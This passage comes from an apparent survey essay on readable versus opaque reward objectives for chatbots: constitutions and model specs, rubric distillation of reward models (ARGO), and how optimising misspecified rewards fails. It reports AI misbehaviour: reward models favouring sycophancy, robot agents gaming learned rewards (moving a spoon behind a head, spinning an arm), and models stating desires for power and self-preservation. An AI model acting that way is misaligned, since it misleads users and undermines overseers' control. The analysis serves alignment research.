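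### Whether good judgment can be codified

It may be impossible to write down everything people want, even with good evidence about it. John McDowell argued in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that good judgment cannot be codified. In his view, a kind person reliably sees what kindness requires without following a rule that someone could spell out. However carefully we wrote such a rule, he argued, a case would eventually arise in which applying it mechanically would strike us as wrong.

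McDowell drew on Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who learns to add 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1,000, then writes 1,004 and 1,008, believing this is the same procedure. The earlier numbers are consistent with that reading, and any further instruction could also be misread. On this view, people continue in the same way because they share a sense of what counts as the same, not because the words allow only one reading. The disagreements between language models given the same principle are consistent with this view, though unclear principles could also produce them.

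Jonathan Dancy argued in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) that a consideration favouring an action in one case may count for nothing, or even against it, in another. If I borrow a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you, but not if I learn that you stole it from the library. He concluded that moral thought does not depend on a supply of general principles.

The warning in the blood-thinner and gym examples behaves like this, but a short formula with a product term handled both examples. More generally, Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that a reason that depends on circumstances is compatible with a principle that states those circumstances. For example, a principle might say that giving someone pleasure is a reason for an action unless the pleasure is sadistic.

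It is unclear whether the list of circumstances ever ends. A warning about stopping a drug is useful unless the user has already spoken to the clinic, but it is useful again if they asked the clinic about a different drug, and so on. The refined principles of Clifford and colleagues also gained exceptions. Six of the ten they print for AlpacaEval contain one, compared with none of the ten originals. Some exceptions, such as "unless excessive detail obscures accuracy", take as much judgment to apply as the principle they qualify.

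Adding more principles doesn't always help. In the same study, accuracy barely improved beyond 20 to 30 principles, and on Chatbot Arena it fell because worse principles began to outvote better ones. The plateau doesn't confirm McDowell's view, because noisy labels and an imperfect search would also produce one. An imperfect code would also be enough for developers if its errors were rarer, or easier to find, than those of an opaque reward model.

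Brad Hooker defends principles because they make people predictable. In *Moral Particularism* (2000), he argues that it would be hard to trust someone who decided each case afresh, with no commitment to giving promises weight. This defence still works if principles are incomplete. For example, a user can rely on a chatbot to mention serious medical risks even if nobody can list every exception to that rule.

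### Rules, standards and a one-line constitution

Lawyers face a practical version of this problem. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguished the two by when someone works out what the law requires. Lawmakers set the speed limit before anyone drives, while a court decides whether a speed was excessive after someone has driven at it.

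A rule therefore takes more work to write than a standard but less work to apply. Suppose a rule takes 1,000 hours to write and one minute to apply to each case, while a standard takes 10 hours to write and 30 minutes to apply. After about 2,050 cases, the rule takes less total time. By this reasoning, rules are better for common, similar situations, and standards are better for rare, varied ones.

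A language model can apply a standard to a new case in seconds. That removes most of the work of judging, and with it one of the main arguments for detailed rules. But Kaplow also counted the effort people spend finding out in advance what the law requires of them. Someone who wants to know what a chatbot will be trained to do has to make a similar effort. They can look up a rule, but with a standard they have to predict what the judge will decide.

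In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment on this choice. They trained two reward models, each with 175 billion parameters. One used specific principles against five traits, including stated desires for power and self-preservation. Each trait had four principles, and the feedback model received these only with questions about that trait. The other reward model used a constitution that amounted to "do what's best for humanity".

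The general constitution discouraged the five traits almost as well as the specific one. It was also better at detecting ordinary harmful content than a reward model trained on human labels. When the researchers used it to train a chatbot, crowdworkers found that chatbot almost as harmless and helpful as one trained with principles aimed at harmful content. The first chatbot also expressed much less desire for power. The earlier principles had apparently omitted power-seeking, while the general constitution covered it without naming it.

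However, the method depended on large models, since smaller ones often failed to recognise the subtler traits. The tests also measured the models' stated preferences, not their behaviour. Kundu and colleagues concluded that specific principles still gave finer control over particular harms. They considered it a serious drawback that the short constitution leaves important questions of value to an opaque model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) develops this objection from a legal perspective. A model will interpret "good for humanity" using its training data, which may favour the most common views in that data, and developers may find this hard to detect before deployment.

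The one-line constitution may have high fidelity, but it is hard to inspect despite being so short. A reader can predict very little from it because nearly all of the objective is in the executor.

### Published constitutions

Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that AI developers around the world have begun to publish documents describing how their models should behave, with little independent guidance on how to write them. These documents are not themselves learned objectives, but companies use them to guide training and to test the trained model.

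Anthropic's first published constitution for Claude, from 2023, was a list of short principles, some based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The version released in January 2026 is a long prose document that mostly explains values and the reasons for them, with only a short list of absolute prohibitions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's document, which consists of principles and rules for action.

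OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) argues that models need detailed guidance because intelligence alone can't settle what "helpful and safe" means when reasonable people disagree about the trade-offs. If that phrase were the only rule, the model would decide what to refuse, and people would have no way to debate what it should refuse. The Spec therefore combines a few hard rules that users can't override, many defaults that they can, and worked examples. OpenAI compares this arrangement to a constitution and its case law, in which rulings on particular cases settle what general words leave open.

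The same document gives a reason the number of rules might shrink. Some rules made up for weaknesses in earlier models. One was an instruction to show working before answering a difficult calculation, which newer models learn to do without being told. If a developer removes such a rule, the model's behaviour need not change, but readers can no longer learn about that behaviour from the text.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. The company also retired much of its detailed guidance. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*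 (2026) reports that the retired guidance covered style and that OpenAI added material on context, oversight and human agency.

The change is smaller than a move from rules to values would suggest. Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The red-line principles are unchanged, and the order of authority among OpenAI, developers and users is fundamentally the same. Mowshowitz objects that the deleted "style" guidance included instructions to love humanity and be curious, which are more than matters of style. Another objection is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what the model should do when two values conflict. Easy examples weaken the case-law approach because the general wording already settles those cases.

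Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI also concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. According to the earlier post, this can happen because training lags behind the text, because it can't cover every situation, or because a model learns to give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. A published constitution is good evidence of what a company intends, but only testing the model can show how closely it follows the constitution.

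### A specific and a general principle for the blood thinners

A developer might write a specific or a general principle for the blood-thinner request. The specific one is "If the user plans to stop a prescribed medicine, prefer the reply that advises them to speak to their clinic first." The general one is "Prefer the reply that is best for the user." The table applies both to four requests for a note.

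| The user wants a note to | Specific principle | General principle |
|---|---|---|
| Stop blood thinners because they feel fine | Favours the warning | Probably favours the warning, but depends on the judge |
| Cancel a gym membership | Does not apply | Probably favours the bare note |
| Confirm that they are stopping blood thinners, as their doctor advised | Favours a needless warning | Favours the bare note if the judge uses the context |
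| Cancel visits from a nurse who gives them injections | Does not apply, since the note mentions no medicine | May favour a warning |

The specific principle gives the right result in the original case with almost any executor. It fails on the third request because it has no exception for a doctor's advice, and on the fourth because it doesn't address the danger. A reader who thought of these cases could predict both failures from the text. The general principle could give the right result in all four cases with a good judge. But one judge might put health first, another might favor writing what the user asked for, and a judge biased toward long replies would add a warning to the gym note.

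OpenAI's new Spec addresses the tension between health and the user's choice. According to a passage Mowshowitz quotes, a model that privately decides what people really want undermines their agency by "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". The model should instead consider how users might respond to information they have overlooked, mention it where appropriate and leave the decision to them. This guidance supports replying with both the note and the warning, rather than giving the note alone or refusing to write it.

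A developer could combine the two approaches by writing a standard such as "Include a warning if stopping could harm the user and they may not know it", followed by rulings on the four requests. Two different language models could then apply this text to a few thousand new requests before any training. If the models disagreed about the nurse's visits, the developer could make a ruling and add it to the text. Clifford and colleagues suggest sending unstable cases like this one to people for review. Comparing the models would miss mistakes that both make, so someone would still have to read a sample of the cases on which they agreed.

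## Reading an opaque objective through a simpler copy

Developers can also leave the objective opaque and read a simpler model fitted to its scores. Researchers call this distillation, the original model the teacher, and the copy the student. If the objective is readable from the start, the text a person checks is also what trains the system. With a copy, the opaque model still trains the system, and the copy only describes that model. Training then keeps the full accuracy of the opaque model, but the description may be wrong.

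*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) writes the task as choosing a copy g of a teacher h, from a readable class, to minimise

L(g, h) + λR(g).

L measures how far the copy differs from the teacher, and R penalises complexity, so a larger λ gives a simpler copy that may match less well. Some methods for small models guarantee a match on every input. For large reward models, developers instead measure the match on a sample of cases. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) points out that this measurement applies only to inputs like those in the sample and does not show whether the teacher is accurate.

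*Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a copy can reveal how its teacher works. One teacher was a published score for whether a person stopped by the New York police has a weapon. It gives three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity and one for a bulge in clothing. The copy could use 40 features, and it recovered these three weights and gave every other feature 0. This was an easy case because the copy's form could represent the teacher exactly, whereas there may be no short text that reproduces a large reward model.

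Tan and colleagues also fitted a second readable model to the actual outcomes and compared it with the copy. On COMPAS, a tool for predicting arrests, the copy rated 18- and 19-year-olds as low risk, while the model fitted to outcomes rated their risk about the highest. A developer could similarly fit one rubric to a reward model and another to the human labels it was trained on. Differences between the rubrics would suggest where the reward model had learned something other than the labelers' preferences.

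### How ARGO writes a rubric

Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, introduced ARGO, an OpenAI method that distils a reward model into a written rubric. A fixed language model, the judge, reads the rubric and decides between two replies, so the result depends on the judge as well as the text. ARGO looks for the rubric that minimises the average, over preference pairs, of

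KL(reward model's probability for reply 1, judge's probability for reply 1).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence defined earlier, so the rubric has to convey how strong a preference is as well as its direction.

ARGO repeats four steps:

1. Generate: a language model writes candidate rubrics, with whatever criteria and scoring scheme it chooses.
2. Score: the judge applies each rubric to the training pairs, and ARGO measures how closely the results match the reward model.
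3. Update: reinforcement learning adjusts the language model that writes the rubrics, making high-scoring ones more likely.
4. Feed back: ARGO reviews the latest attempts and rewrites the instructions for the next round to reflect what worked.

### What the rubrics exposed

Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models. They had trained one on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users (Population A) and the other on the preferences of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better (Population B). The two groups also saw different requests and replies, so not every difference between the rubrics comes from differences between the people.

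In one of the best rubrics for the ordinary users' reward model, relevance and concrete deliverables came first, and accuracy was fourth of eight criteria. Code, lists and names were "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". According to the rubric, the reward model also seemed to prefer replies that accepted the user's premise and confidently confirmed their view, and to penalise caution and refusals to guess. Sodhi and colleagues describe this as mild sycophancy, and warn that training on it could lead a chatbot to produce exactly what users ask for while hallucinating more. The experts' rubric put more emphasis on accuracy, exact compliance with instructions and few extras, and penalised false claims of having done something, such as sending an email.

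These preferences could matter for the blood-thinner request, which assumes that someone who feels fine can stop taking the drug. A reward model that favours responses accepting this premise might prefer the bare note. The experts' dislike of extra tips could have the same effect, although their rubric also includes a safety criterion. Reading either rubric would give a developer a reason to test the reward model on this request.

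ARGO revealed another questionable priority in a reward model for the appearance of web pages. The rubrics gave the most weight to content, layout and typography, and less to whether the page worked. In one example, the reward model preferred a page with broken buttons because its layout was stronger.

### What 76% agreement leaves unexplained

For the ordinary users' data, rubrics fitted to the reward model's labels were about 76% accurate, compared with about 64% for rubrics fitted to people's raw choices. Sodhi and colleagues think this is because the reward model smooths out noise in the choices, leaving a cleaner pattern for a rubric to capture.

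The post does not specify whether the 64% is agreement with the reward model or with people. If it is with the reward model, the rubrics fitted to that model had an obvious advantage. If it is with people, noise in their choices would lower the figure. Either way, the figures don't show that the 76% rubrics match people better. Suppose the reward model matches people's choices on 75% of pairs, and a rubric is equally likely to disagree with the model whether the model matches people or not. The rubric would then match people on 0.76 × 0.75 + 0.24 × 0.25, or 63%, of pairs.

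At 76% agreement, someone who applied the rubric exactly as the judge does would wrongly predict the reward model's choice on 24 of every 100 pairs. Guessing would get 50 wrong, so using the rubric avoids only 52% of the errors made by guessing. Some of the remaining disagreements may be near-ties, such as when the reward model gives a reply 51% and the judge gives it 49%. Others may be concentrated in one rare kind of request, such as notes about stopping a medicine, and the rubric would then misdescribe how the reward model scores replies to those requests.

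Rudin argues that any simpler copy must be wrong somewhere, because a perfect one would make the original unnecessary. If a copy agrees with the original 90% of the time, it misdescribes the other 10%, and a reader who cannot tell which cases those are has reason to doubt the copy in every case.

A copy can also match the original model's outputs while relying on different inputs. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin replies that COMPAS might use only factors such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. Tan and colleagues developed a test for missing inputs. If a dataset lacks a useful feature that the original model had, the copy and a model fitted to real outcomes should tend to make large errors on the same people. ProPublica's data showed this pattern,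 so they probably lacked at least one important input to COMPAS, and a copy without that input may rely on features correlated with it instead.

The same could happen with a rubric. The judge might match a reward model by favouring a confident tone when the reward model actually favours long replies, which tend to sound confident. A developer who removed overconfident replies from the training data might then leave the preference for long replies in place.

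Rudin suggests calling copies "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. ARGO's rubrics are still useful as summaries, because each line gives developers something to check on the reward model itself. Such a check revealed the broken buttons. But a developer who finds nothing wrong in a rubric with 76% agreement can't conclude that the reward model has no serious faults.

### Rubrics without gates or weights

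The experts' rubrics became simpler as training went on. In the first 200 steps they contained gates, which capped a reply's total score if, for example, it gave instructions that facilitated harm. Over the next 400 steps they used percentage weights, including 30% for fulfilling the task, 15% for conciseness and 5% for safety. After that, most gates and weights disappeared, and the judge decided how to combine the criteria. Accuracy rose sharply twice over the same period. Sodhi and colleagues explain that the early schemes were brittle and easy to misapply.

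Losing the weights made the rubrics harder to audit in one respect. Suppose the reply with the warning about blood thinners scores four points higher on safety and two points lower on conciseness, and the replies are otherwise equal. With the weights above, the warning gains 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 and loses 0.15 × 2 = 0.3, so the bare note scores higher overall. A reader could do this calculation, decide that safety counts for too little and check whether the rubric's separate profile for medical topics corrects it. In the later rubric, safety and "minimal extras" appear in the same list, and only the judge determines which one takes priority.

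Written weights are informative only if the judge follows them. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites measurements of how well judges' scores on separate criteria account for their overall verdicts. Even with the best-fitting weights and combinations of criteria, the scores explained 74% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and only 10% in those of a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters. ARGO's rubrics may therefore have lost less auditability than it seemed. To ensure that the weights are applied, a developer could have the judge score each criterion separately and use a program to calculate the weighted total, though this might match the reward model less closely.

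### Changing the copy and changing the model

Deleting "confident tone" from a rubric does not change the reward model it describes. The developer could use the rubric to find and relabel the responsible pairs, as the researchers did with refusals on LMArena. Or they could train the chatbot on the edited rubric, but the objective would then also differ from the reward model wherever the rubric had failed to capture it. Sodhi and colleagues caution that it is unclear how reliably such edits would improve the chatbot without causing new problems.

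*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) tested edits to an objective that was readable from the start. The reward was a weighted sum of 89 criteria taken from Claude's constitution, with weights fitted to a language model's own judgments of which replies best followed that constitution. For one of three models, Gemma 3, anyone reading the weights could see an error, because the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive although the constitution discourages it.

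The researchers then added penalties for sycophancy, chose the highest-scoring reply to each request from a fixed set and trained the models on those replies. With larger penalties, the models' ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it. This also held for arguments, although the training covered only poems and mathematical solutions. The result is encouraging for editing, but it doesn't settle the question for ARGO, because the readable sum in this experiment was the actual objective. Choosing from fixed replies also gave the models less opportunity to exploit gaps in the criteria than ordinary reinforcement learning would.

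### Examining the original directly

A developer who distrusts copies can experiment on the reward model itself. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024), Jiang, Bewley and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite replies along 15 named attributes, such as harmlessness, assertiveness and verbosity, to make the preferred reply worse or the rejected one better. They then checked whether the reward model's choice changed. In an example about school exams, the reward model still chose the preferred reply after GPT-4o made it vague, but not after GPT-4o made it encourage cheating.

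This method could test a line in a rubric, for instance by rewriting confident replies in a tentative tone. It does not require a faithful copy, but it covers only the attributes someone has listed, and a rewrite that changes the tone may also change the length.

Another approach is to break the score down inside the network. A typical reward model's score is a weighted sum of its final activations, which are the sum of what each part of each layer added. Linear attribution uses this to divide the score exactly into contributions from the parts. Because the method involves no approximation, it might seem to avoid the objection to copies.

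Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared these contributions with the effect of changing each part's activations. Nadaf ran the network on the preferred reply, replaced one part's activations with those from the rejected reply and measured how much the score changed. Across 64 parts, the rank correlation between contribution and effect averaged −0.26 for one reward model, Skywork, and −0.03 for another, ArmoRM. A correlation of 1 would mean that both methods ranked the parts in the same order.

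In one Skywork comparison, a part of the last layer made the largest contribution, 5.6 points, but replacing it had almost no effect. Replacing the corresponding part of the first layer changed the score by 30.3 points. Nadaf's explanation is that other parts can compensate for a change to a late part, but everything later depends on the early parts.

The evidence is limited because Nadaf tested only one preference pair for each of three qualities on each model. The first layer's large effect is also not very surprising, since replacing its activations throughout a reply is close to replacing the reply itself. Still, the example shows that an exact account of how a score adds up can be a poor guide to what would change it.

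Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, simplify a reward without approximating it, using the fact that different rewards can favour exactly the same behaviour. They give each state s of the world a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add

γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state)

to the reward for each step, where γ discounts later rewards. If γ is 1 and an agent passes through states with potentials of 0, 3, 5 and 0, the additions are 3, 2 and −5, which cancel out. More generally, the total added depends only on where the agent starts, so the ranking of behaviours stays the same.

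Jenner and Gleave's method searches for the potentials that make a reward easiest to read, for example by making most of its values close to zero. In a small grid world, it turned a reward that varied confusingly with the distance to a goal into something close to the original, which was 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. But rewards learned from preferences in the same world still looked very noisy afterwards. Jenner and Gleave take this as a sign that the learned rewards were not just complicated versions of the true one. The method is also of little use for reward models that score whole replies, because these have no intermediate steps whose rewards could cancel.

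### Using a flexible model to find what a readable one omits

People can also use a flexible model to improve a readable objective, which then replaces the model. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) developed such a method in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*. They used 15.2 million decisions from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car should kill. Each of these decisions was between two groups of pedestrians.

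Their first readable model gave each type of person or animal a value and added up the values on each side. A second had only two penalties, one for making the car swerve and one for pedestrians who were crossing illegally. A third, the hybrid, combined the two. They also trained a neural network on essentially the same inputs. The last column of the table applies the share-of-signal ratio to their results:

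| Model | Accuracy | AUC | Share of the network's signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties only | 63.0% | 0.631 | 39% |
| Values only | 71.9% | 0.779 | 84% |
| Hybrid | 75.6% | 0.814 | 94% |
| Hybrid after four rounds of additions | 76.8% | 0.830 | 99% |
| Neural network | 76.8% | 0.833 | 100% |

To find what the hybrid lacked, the researchers looked for dilemmas where its predictions differed most from the network's. They didn't compare its predictions with people's actual choices because the largest differences in a large dataset are often noise. In the most extreme case, 99.4% of 649 participants apparently chose to kill four people instead of a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11% to 26% chose to kill the people. The network predicted 17% for the odd case, which is probably closer to the truth. Comparing against a network works better once its errors are smaller than the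 noise in the data, which requires a large dataset. On small samples, the network predicted worse than the hybrid.

The hybrid differed most from the network when a person was crossing illegally, an animal was crossing legally, and saving the person meant swerving. The hybrid added its two penalties together and often predicted that people would save the animal, but most participants saved the person. The researchers therefore added a rule that favours humans over animals, along with rules for five other contrasts, such as young against old. Later rounds added rules for doctors and pregnant women, then combinations of up to three conditions. The original gap in accuracy was only 1.2 points, even though the hybrid made consistent errors in predicting whether people would save a human.

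One later rule made an exception for criminals, because participants were less likely to save them over animals than to save other people. In a preregistered experiment, new participants saved criminals over a dog 11% to 28% less often than they saved other humans. The exception improves the model's predictions, but a developer might reasonably refuse to include it in an objective for a real car. Because a person adds each rule, that person can accept the preference for humans over animals and reject the exception.

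For the same reason, Rudin's objection has less force here. People use the network only to find what to add, and they can read the model that will be deployed. Similarly, a network trained on chatbot preferences could help people notice that a tree penalises every warning, because the two would score answers about blood thinners differently. The comparison would not help if the network had made the same mistake.

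Later work reduced the need for a large dataset. *Centaur* (2024) presents a model trained on many psychology experiments, which can serve as the flexible model for a new experiment. The researchers used it to study how fewer than 100 people chose between products that experts had rated. An existing readable model failed on cases where people chose the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert had approved it.

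Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025), in *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, then automated the revisions. A language model received the cases where Centaur predicted better than the readable model and rewrote the readable model's code, five times in each run. The resulting models averaged 80.7 on a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better. The best model scored 71.7, slightly better than Centaur's 72.5. This model gave extra weight to the most reliable expert, a compromise between following that expert alone and counting all four.

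The language model was used only to improve predictions about people, which suits psychology. If developers used a language model to revise a learned objective automatically, the model could add an exception like the one for criminals unless someone reviewed each change.

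## What happens when a restricted objective is optimised

Even an objective with high pairwise accuracy can lead to bad behaviour, because optimisation selects the replies with the highest scores, and these include any that the objective greatly overrates. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is of a bad type that gets the objective's top score. Only 0.2% of random pairs contain such a reply, so the error lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. But a developer who generates 1,000 replies to a request and keeps the one with the highest score will keep a bad reply 63% of the time.

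In October 2026, Li and colleagues found that a probe's benchmark accuracy didn't predict how much it improved the replies chosen by best-of-N selection, even with 16 candidates. In this method, a model generates N replies and a developer keeps the one the probe scores highest. Their probes scored replies about images in captioning and question-answering tasks. On one set of hard questions, the probe on the smallest network did 3.6 points better than a probe on a larger network, although the second probe had higher benchmark accuracy.

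They also retrained a probe on the generator's own replies, which automatic checks had labelled right or wrong. Its accuracy on a preference benchmark was 61.5%, compared with 66.9% and 68.2% for two earlier probes. Yet choosing captions with it reduced the rate of hallucinated objects by 5.1 points, while choosing them with the earlier probes did no better than using the generator's default captions. The gain may be narrow, since the same check labelled the training captions and measured the result.

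Narrow classes of objectives tend to leave out relevant terms, while flexible classes have more room for spurious ones. Either fault can be almost undetectable on test pairs but lead to poor results when the objective is optimised.

### Omission in a small example

Suppose a reply to the blood-thinner request divides the reader's attention between the note itself and safety information. Let x and y be the two shares, so x + y = 1, and let the reply's true value be √x + √y. The square roots make each extra bit of attention to the same thing worth less than the last. An even split is best, with a value of 2√0.5, or about 1.41. Optimising an objective that depends only on x sets y to 0, which reduces the true value to 1, the lowest of any split.

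If all the replies that judges compare have x below 0.5, the reply with more x is always better, so this objective, which scores x alone, could have passed every accuracy test. Optimising it helps at first. If the chatbot starts at x = 0.2, raising x to 0.5 increases the true value from 1.34 to 1.41, but the true value is back to 1.34 at x = 0.8 and keeps falling as x increases further.

We can compare omission with other faults by adding z, the share of attention that goes to worthless padding, so that x + y + z = 1.

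| Objective | Split that maximises it | True value | Share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| √x + √y | x = 0.5, y = 0.5 | 1.41 | 100% |
| x | x = 1 | 1.00 | 71% |
| 2√x + √y | x = 0.8, y = 0.2 | 1.34 | 95% |
| √x + √y + √z | 0.33 each | 1.15 | 82% |
| √x + √y + 5z | x = 0.01, y = 0.01, z = 0.98 | 0.20 | 14% |

Giving the note twice its proper weight causes a loss of only 5%, much less than leaving safety out does. If real preferences are at all like this, the designer of a short objective should include more considerations with rough weights before trying to get a few weights exactly right. A spurious term can do less damage than an omission or far more, as the last two rows show, because each extra unit of padding adds less and less to √z but always adds the same amount to 5z.

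The loss from omitting y also depends on the square roots. If the true value were x + y, there would be no loss, because x could fully replace y.

### When omission becomes arbitrarily costly

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result about omission. They make five main assumptions:

- The world has L attributes, and people's true utility rises with every one of them.
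- Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually requires lowering another.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it can't fall.
- The objective depends on fewer than L attributes, and rises with each of them.
- The system keeps improving the objective until it approaches the highest possible score.

Their first theorem is that if the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its floor. The proof is that if one were above its floor, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective. This would increase the score, so the state would not be final.

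This need not be a disaster. In the example above, the floor for safety information is 0, and the reply is still worth 1. The second theorem assumes that moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Under that assumption, optimisation will push true utility down to any given level, however low, if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. This happens whichever attributes the designer includes and however the system optimises them. For a chatbot, a low floor might mean that a reply can contain dangerous advice as well as lack a warning.

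One example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they include only the first two in the objective because the others are harder to measure. True utility is the sum of all four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Dividing the resources evenly among all four gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20, while dividing them evenly between two gives a total of about 14.1. In the simulation, true utility rose at first and then fell. It ended below its starting level whichever two attributes the objective included.

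The theorems apply to opaque objectives as much as to readable ones, since a network trained on pairs that never differ in safety will also omit safety. They assume strong competition for resources and unlimited optimisation. In a real chatbot, though, a warning takes only one sentence, so it competes weakly with the rest of a reply, and developers usually stop training long before the score reaches its maximum. The theorems are therefore better evidence about the direction of the damage than about its size.

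Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine three remedies:

- Hold the omitted attributes fixed. Any gain in the objective is then a real gain, provided the objective values the included attributes correctly. But this is hard to do for a large and unknown set of attributes.
- Update the objective regularly. At each step, people include the attributes that currently bring the most utility per unit of resources. This guarantees improvement for a while if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react.
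- Combine the two. At each step, people include only the attributes that bring the most and the least utility per unit of resources, and the system holds the rest fixed. Under some further assumptions, the process converges to the best possible state.

The last two remedies let a short objective work well over time, even though it is always incomplete. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares this to business contracts that the parties leave incomplete because they expect to renegotiate once they know more. But someone still has to notice which omitted attribute is getting scarce, and a designer who has never thought of safety information will not add it at the next update.

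### Whether value is fragile

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the much broader claim in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future shaped by goals that don't inherit human values in reliable detail would contain "almost nothing of worth". He thought omitting a single value could be enough to cause this. For example, an AI with most of our values but no dislike of repetition might find one excellent experience and repeat it forever.

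Part of the disagreement is about whether values add up or depend on one another. If the true value is √x + √y, losing y leaves 71% of the best result. If it is √x × √y, losing y leaves nothing, however large x becomes. In Yudkowsky's example, values seem to depend on one another, because endless repetition could ruin an otherwise good life. Many features of a chatbot's reply probably add up, though a dangerous omission in medical advice may be an exception.

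*On the fragility of values* objects that values are fragile only while someone is defining them. Once an AI's objective includes them all, adding an unrelated goal need not do much harm. Suppose an AI maximises U + W, where U is everything people value and W is an unrelated goal. If W can vary by at most 1, adding it can't lower U by more than 1, because a larger loss would lower the total. In the table, adding √z, which can never exceed 1, lowers U by 0.26. Adding 5z, which can reach 5, lowers U by 1.21.

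This gives readable forms an advantage over opaque networks. In a tree or rule list, anyone can work out the most a term could add to the score and decide whether that is too much. The same is true of a weighted sum if each feature has a fixed range, as when a language model rates it from 1 to 10. But the argument does not apply to omissions, which the essay concedes are dangerous.

A reply to the essay raises a different objection, that people can get a lot of something nobody is maximising. For example, the modern economy produces plenty of carbon dioxide, though nobody is trying to produce it. Similarly, a chatbot trained only to write well-informed replies might mention the clinic anyway. Relying on this is reasonable when the omitted thing usually accompanies something in the objective, but the first theorem shows why it becomes less reasonable as optimisation continues. It is also much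 safer when choosing among four replies than when training a model for thousands of steps.

### Spurious terms in flexible objectives

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied spurious terms in three simulated tasks, in which a robot arm had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon or scratch an itch on a person's arm. For each task, they generated 324 runs by adding varying amounts of random action to an expert's behaviour. They labelled all 52,326 pairs of runs using a known true reward and fitted a neural network to the labels. They then trained one agent on the network's reward and another on the true reward.

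| Task | Network's accuracy on test pairs | Success of agent trained on the network | Success of agent trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In each task, the network scored the agent trained on it higher than the successful agent. The failures therefore came from the learned objective, not from poor optimisation.

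In the feeding task, the network learned to reward a lower signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, when it should have rewarded a shorter distance. The two were almost the same in the training runs, because nearly all of them approached the mouth from the front. When the robot optimised the learned reward, it moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head, because that made the difference negative. In the reaching task, good runs in the data happened to have slightly higher joint speeds, so the agent learned to fold its arm and spin very fast.

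Tien and colleagues also tested omission by hiding the food from the reward network in the feeding task. The agent's success rate fell to 4%, compared with 97% when the network had all the relevant information. The agent moved the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time even though it couldn't observe the food, so the failures came from the omission in the objective.

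Larger networks did not reliably bring the learned reward closer to the true one. The researchers measured the distance between the two rewards on a scale where 0 means they are equivalent. On situations from the training data, a larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one (0.210 against 0.233). It was further away on situations that agents reached by optimising the rewards (0.707 against 0.598), so a developer who compared the networks only on the training data would have chosen the wrong one.

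The evidence that small classes are safer is mixed. In the feeding task, larger networks led to better behaviour when there was plenty of data, but to worse behaviour when there was little, as expected from the theory of estimation error. Nobody could read even the smaller network, which had two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. The study therefore shows that extra capacity can worsen behaviour, but not whether a short tree would have done better.

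Choosing better features had a clearer effect. In the scratching task, adding data, enlarging the network and removing irrelevant inputs all failed to produce a working reward. Performance improved drastically when the researchers gave the network one extra input, which recorded whether the robot had just made a proper scratching motion. The network could already have computed this from its other inputs, but it hadn't learned to do so. Designers of readable objectives have to define features like this anyway.

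### When a restriction blocks a spurious term

A restriction blocks a spurious term only if no function in the class can express that term or a correlate of it. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) mentions the video game CoinRun, in which the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. An agent can therefore learn to run to the right rather than to get the coin. An objective whose only input is whether the agent has touched the coin can't reward running to the right for its own sake.

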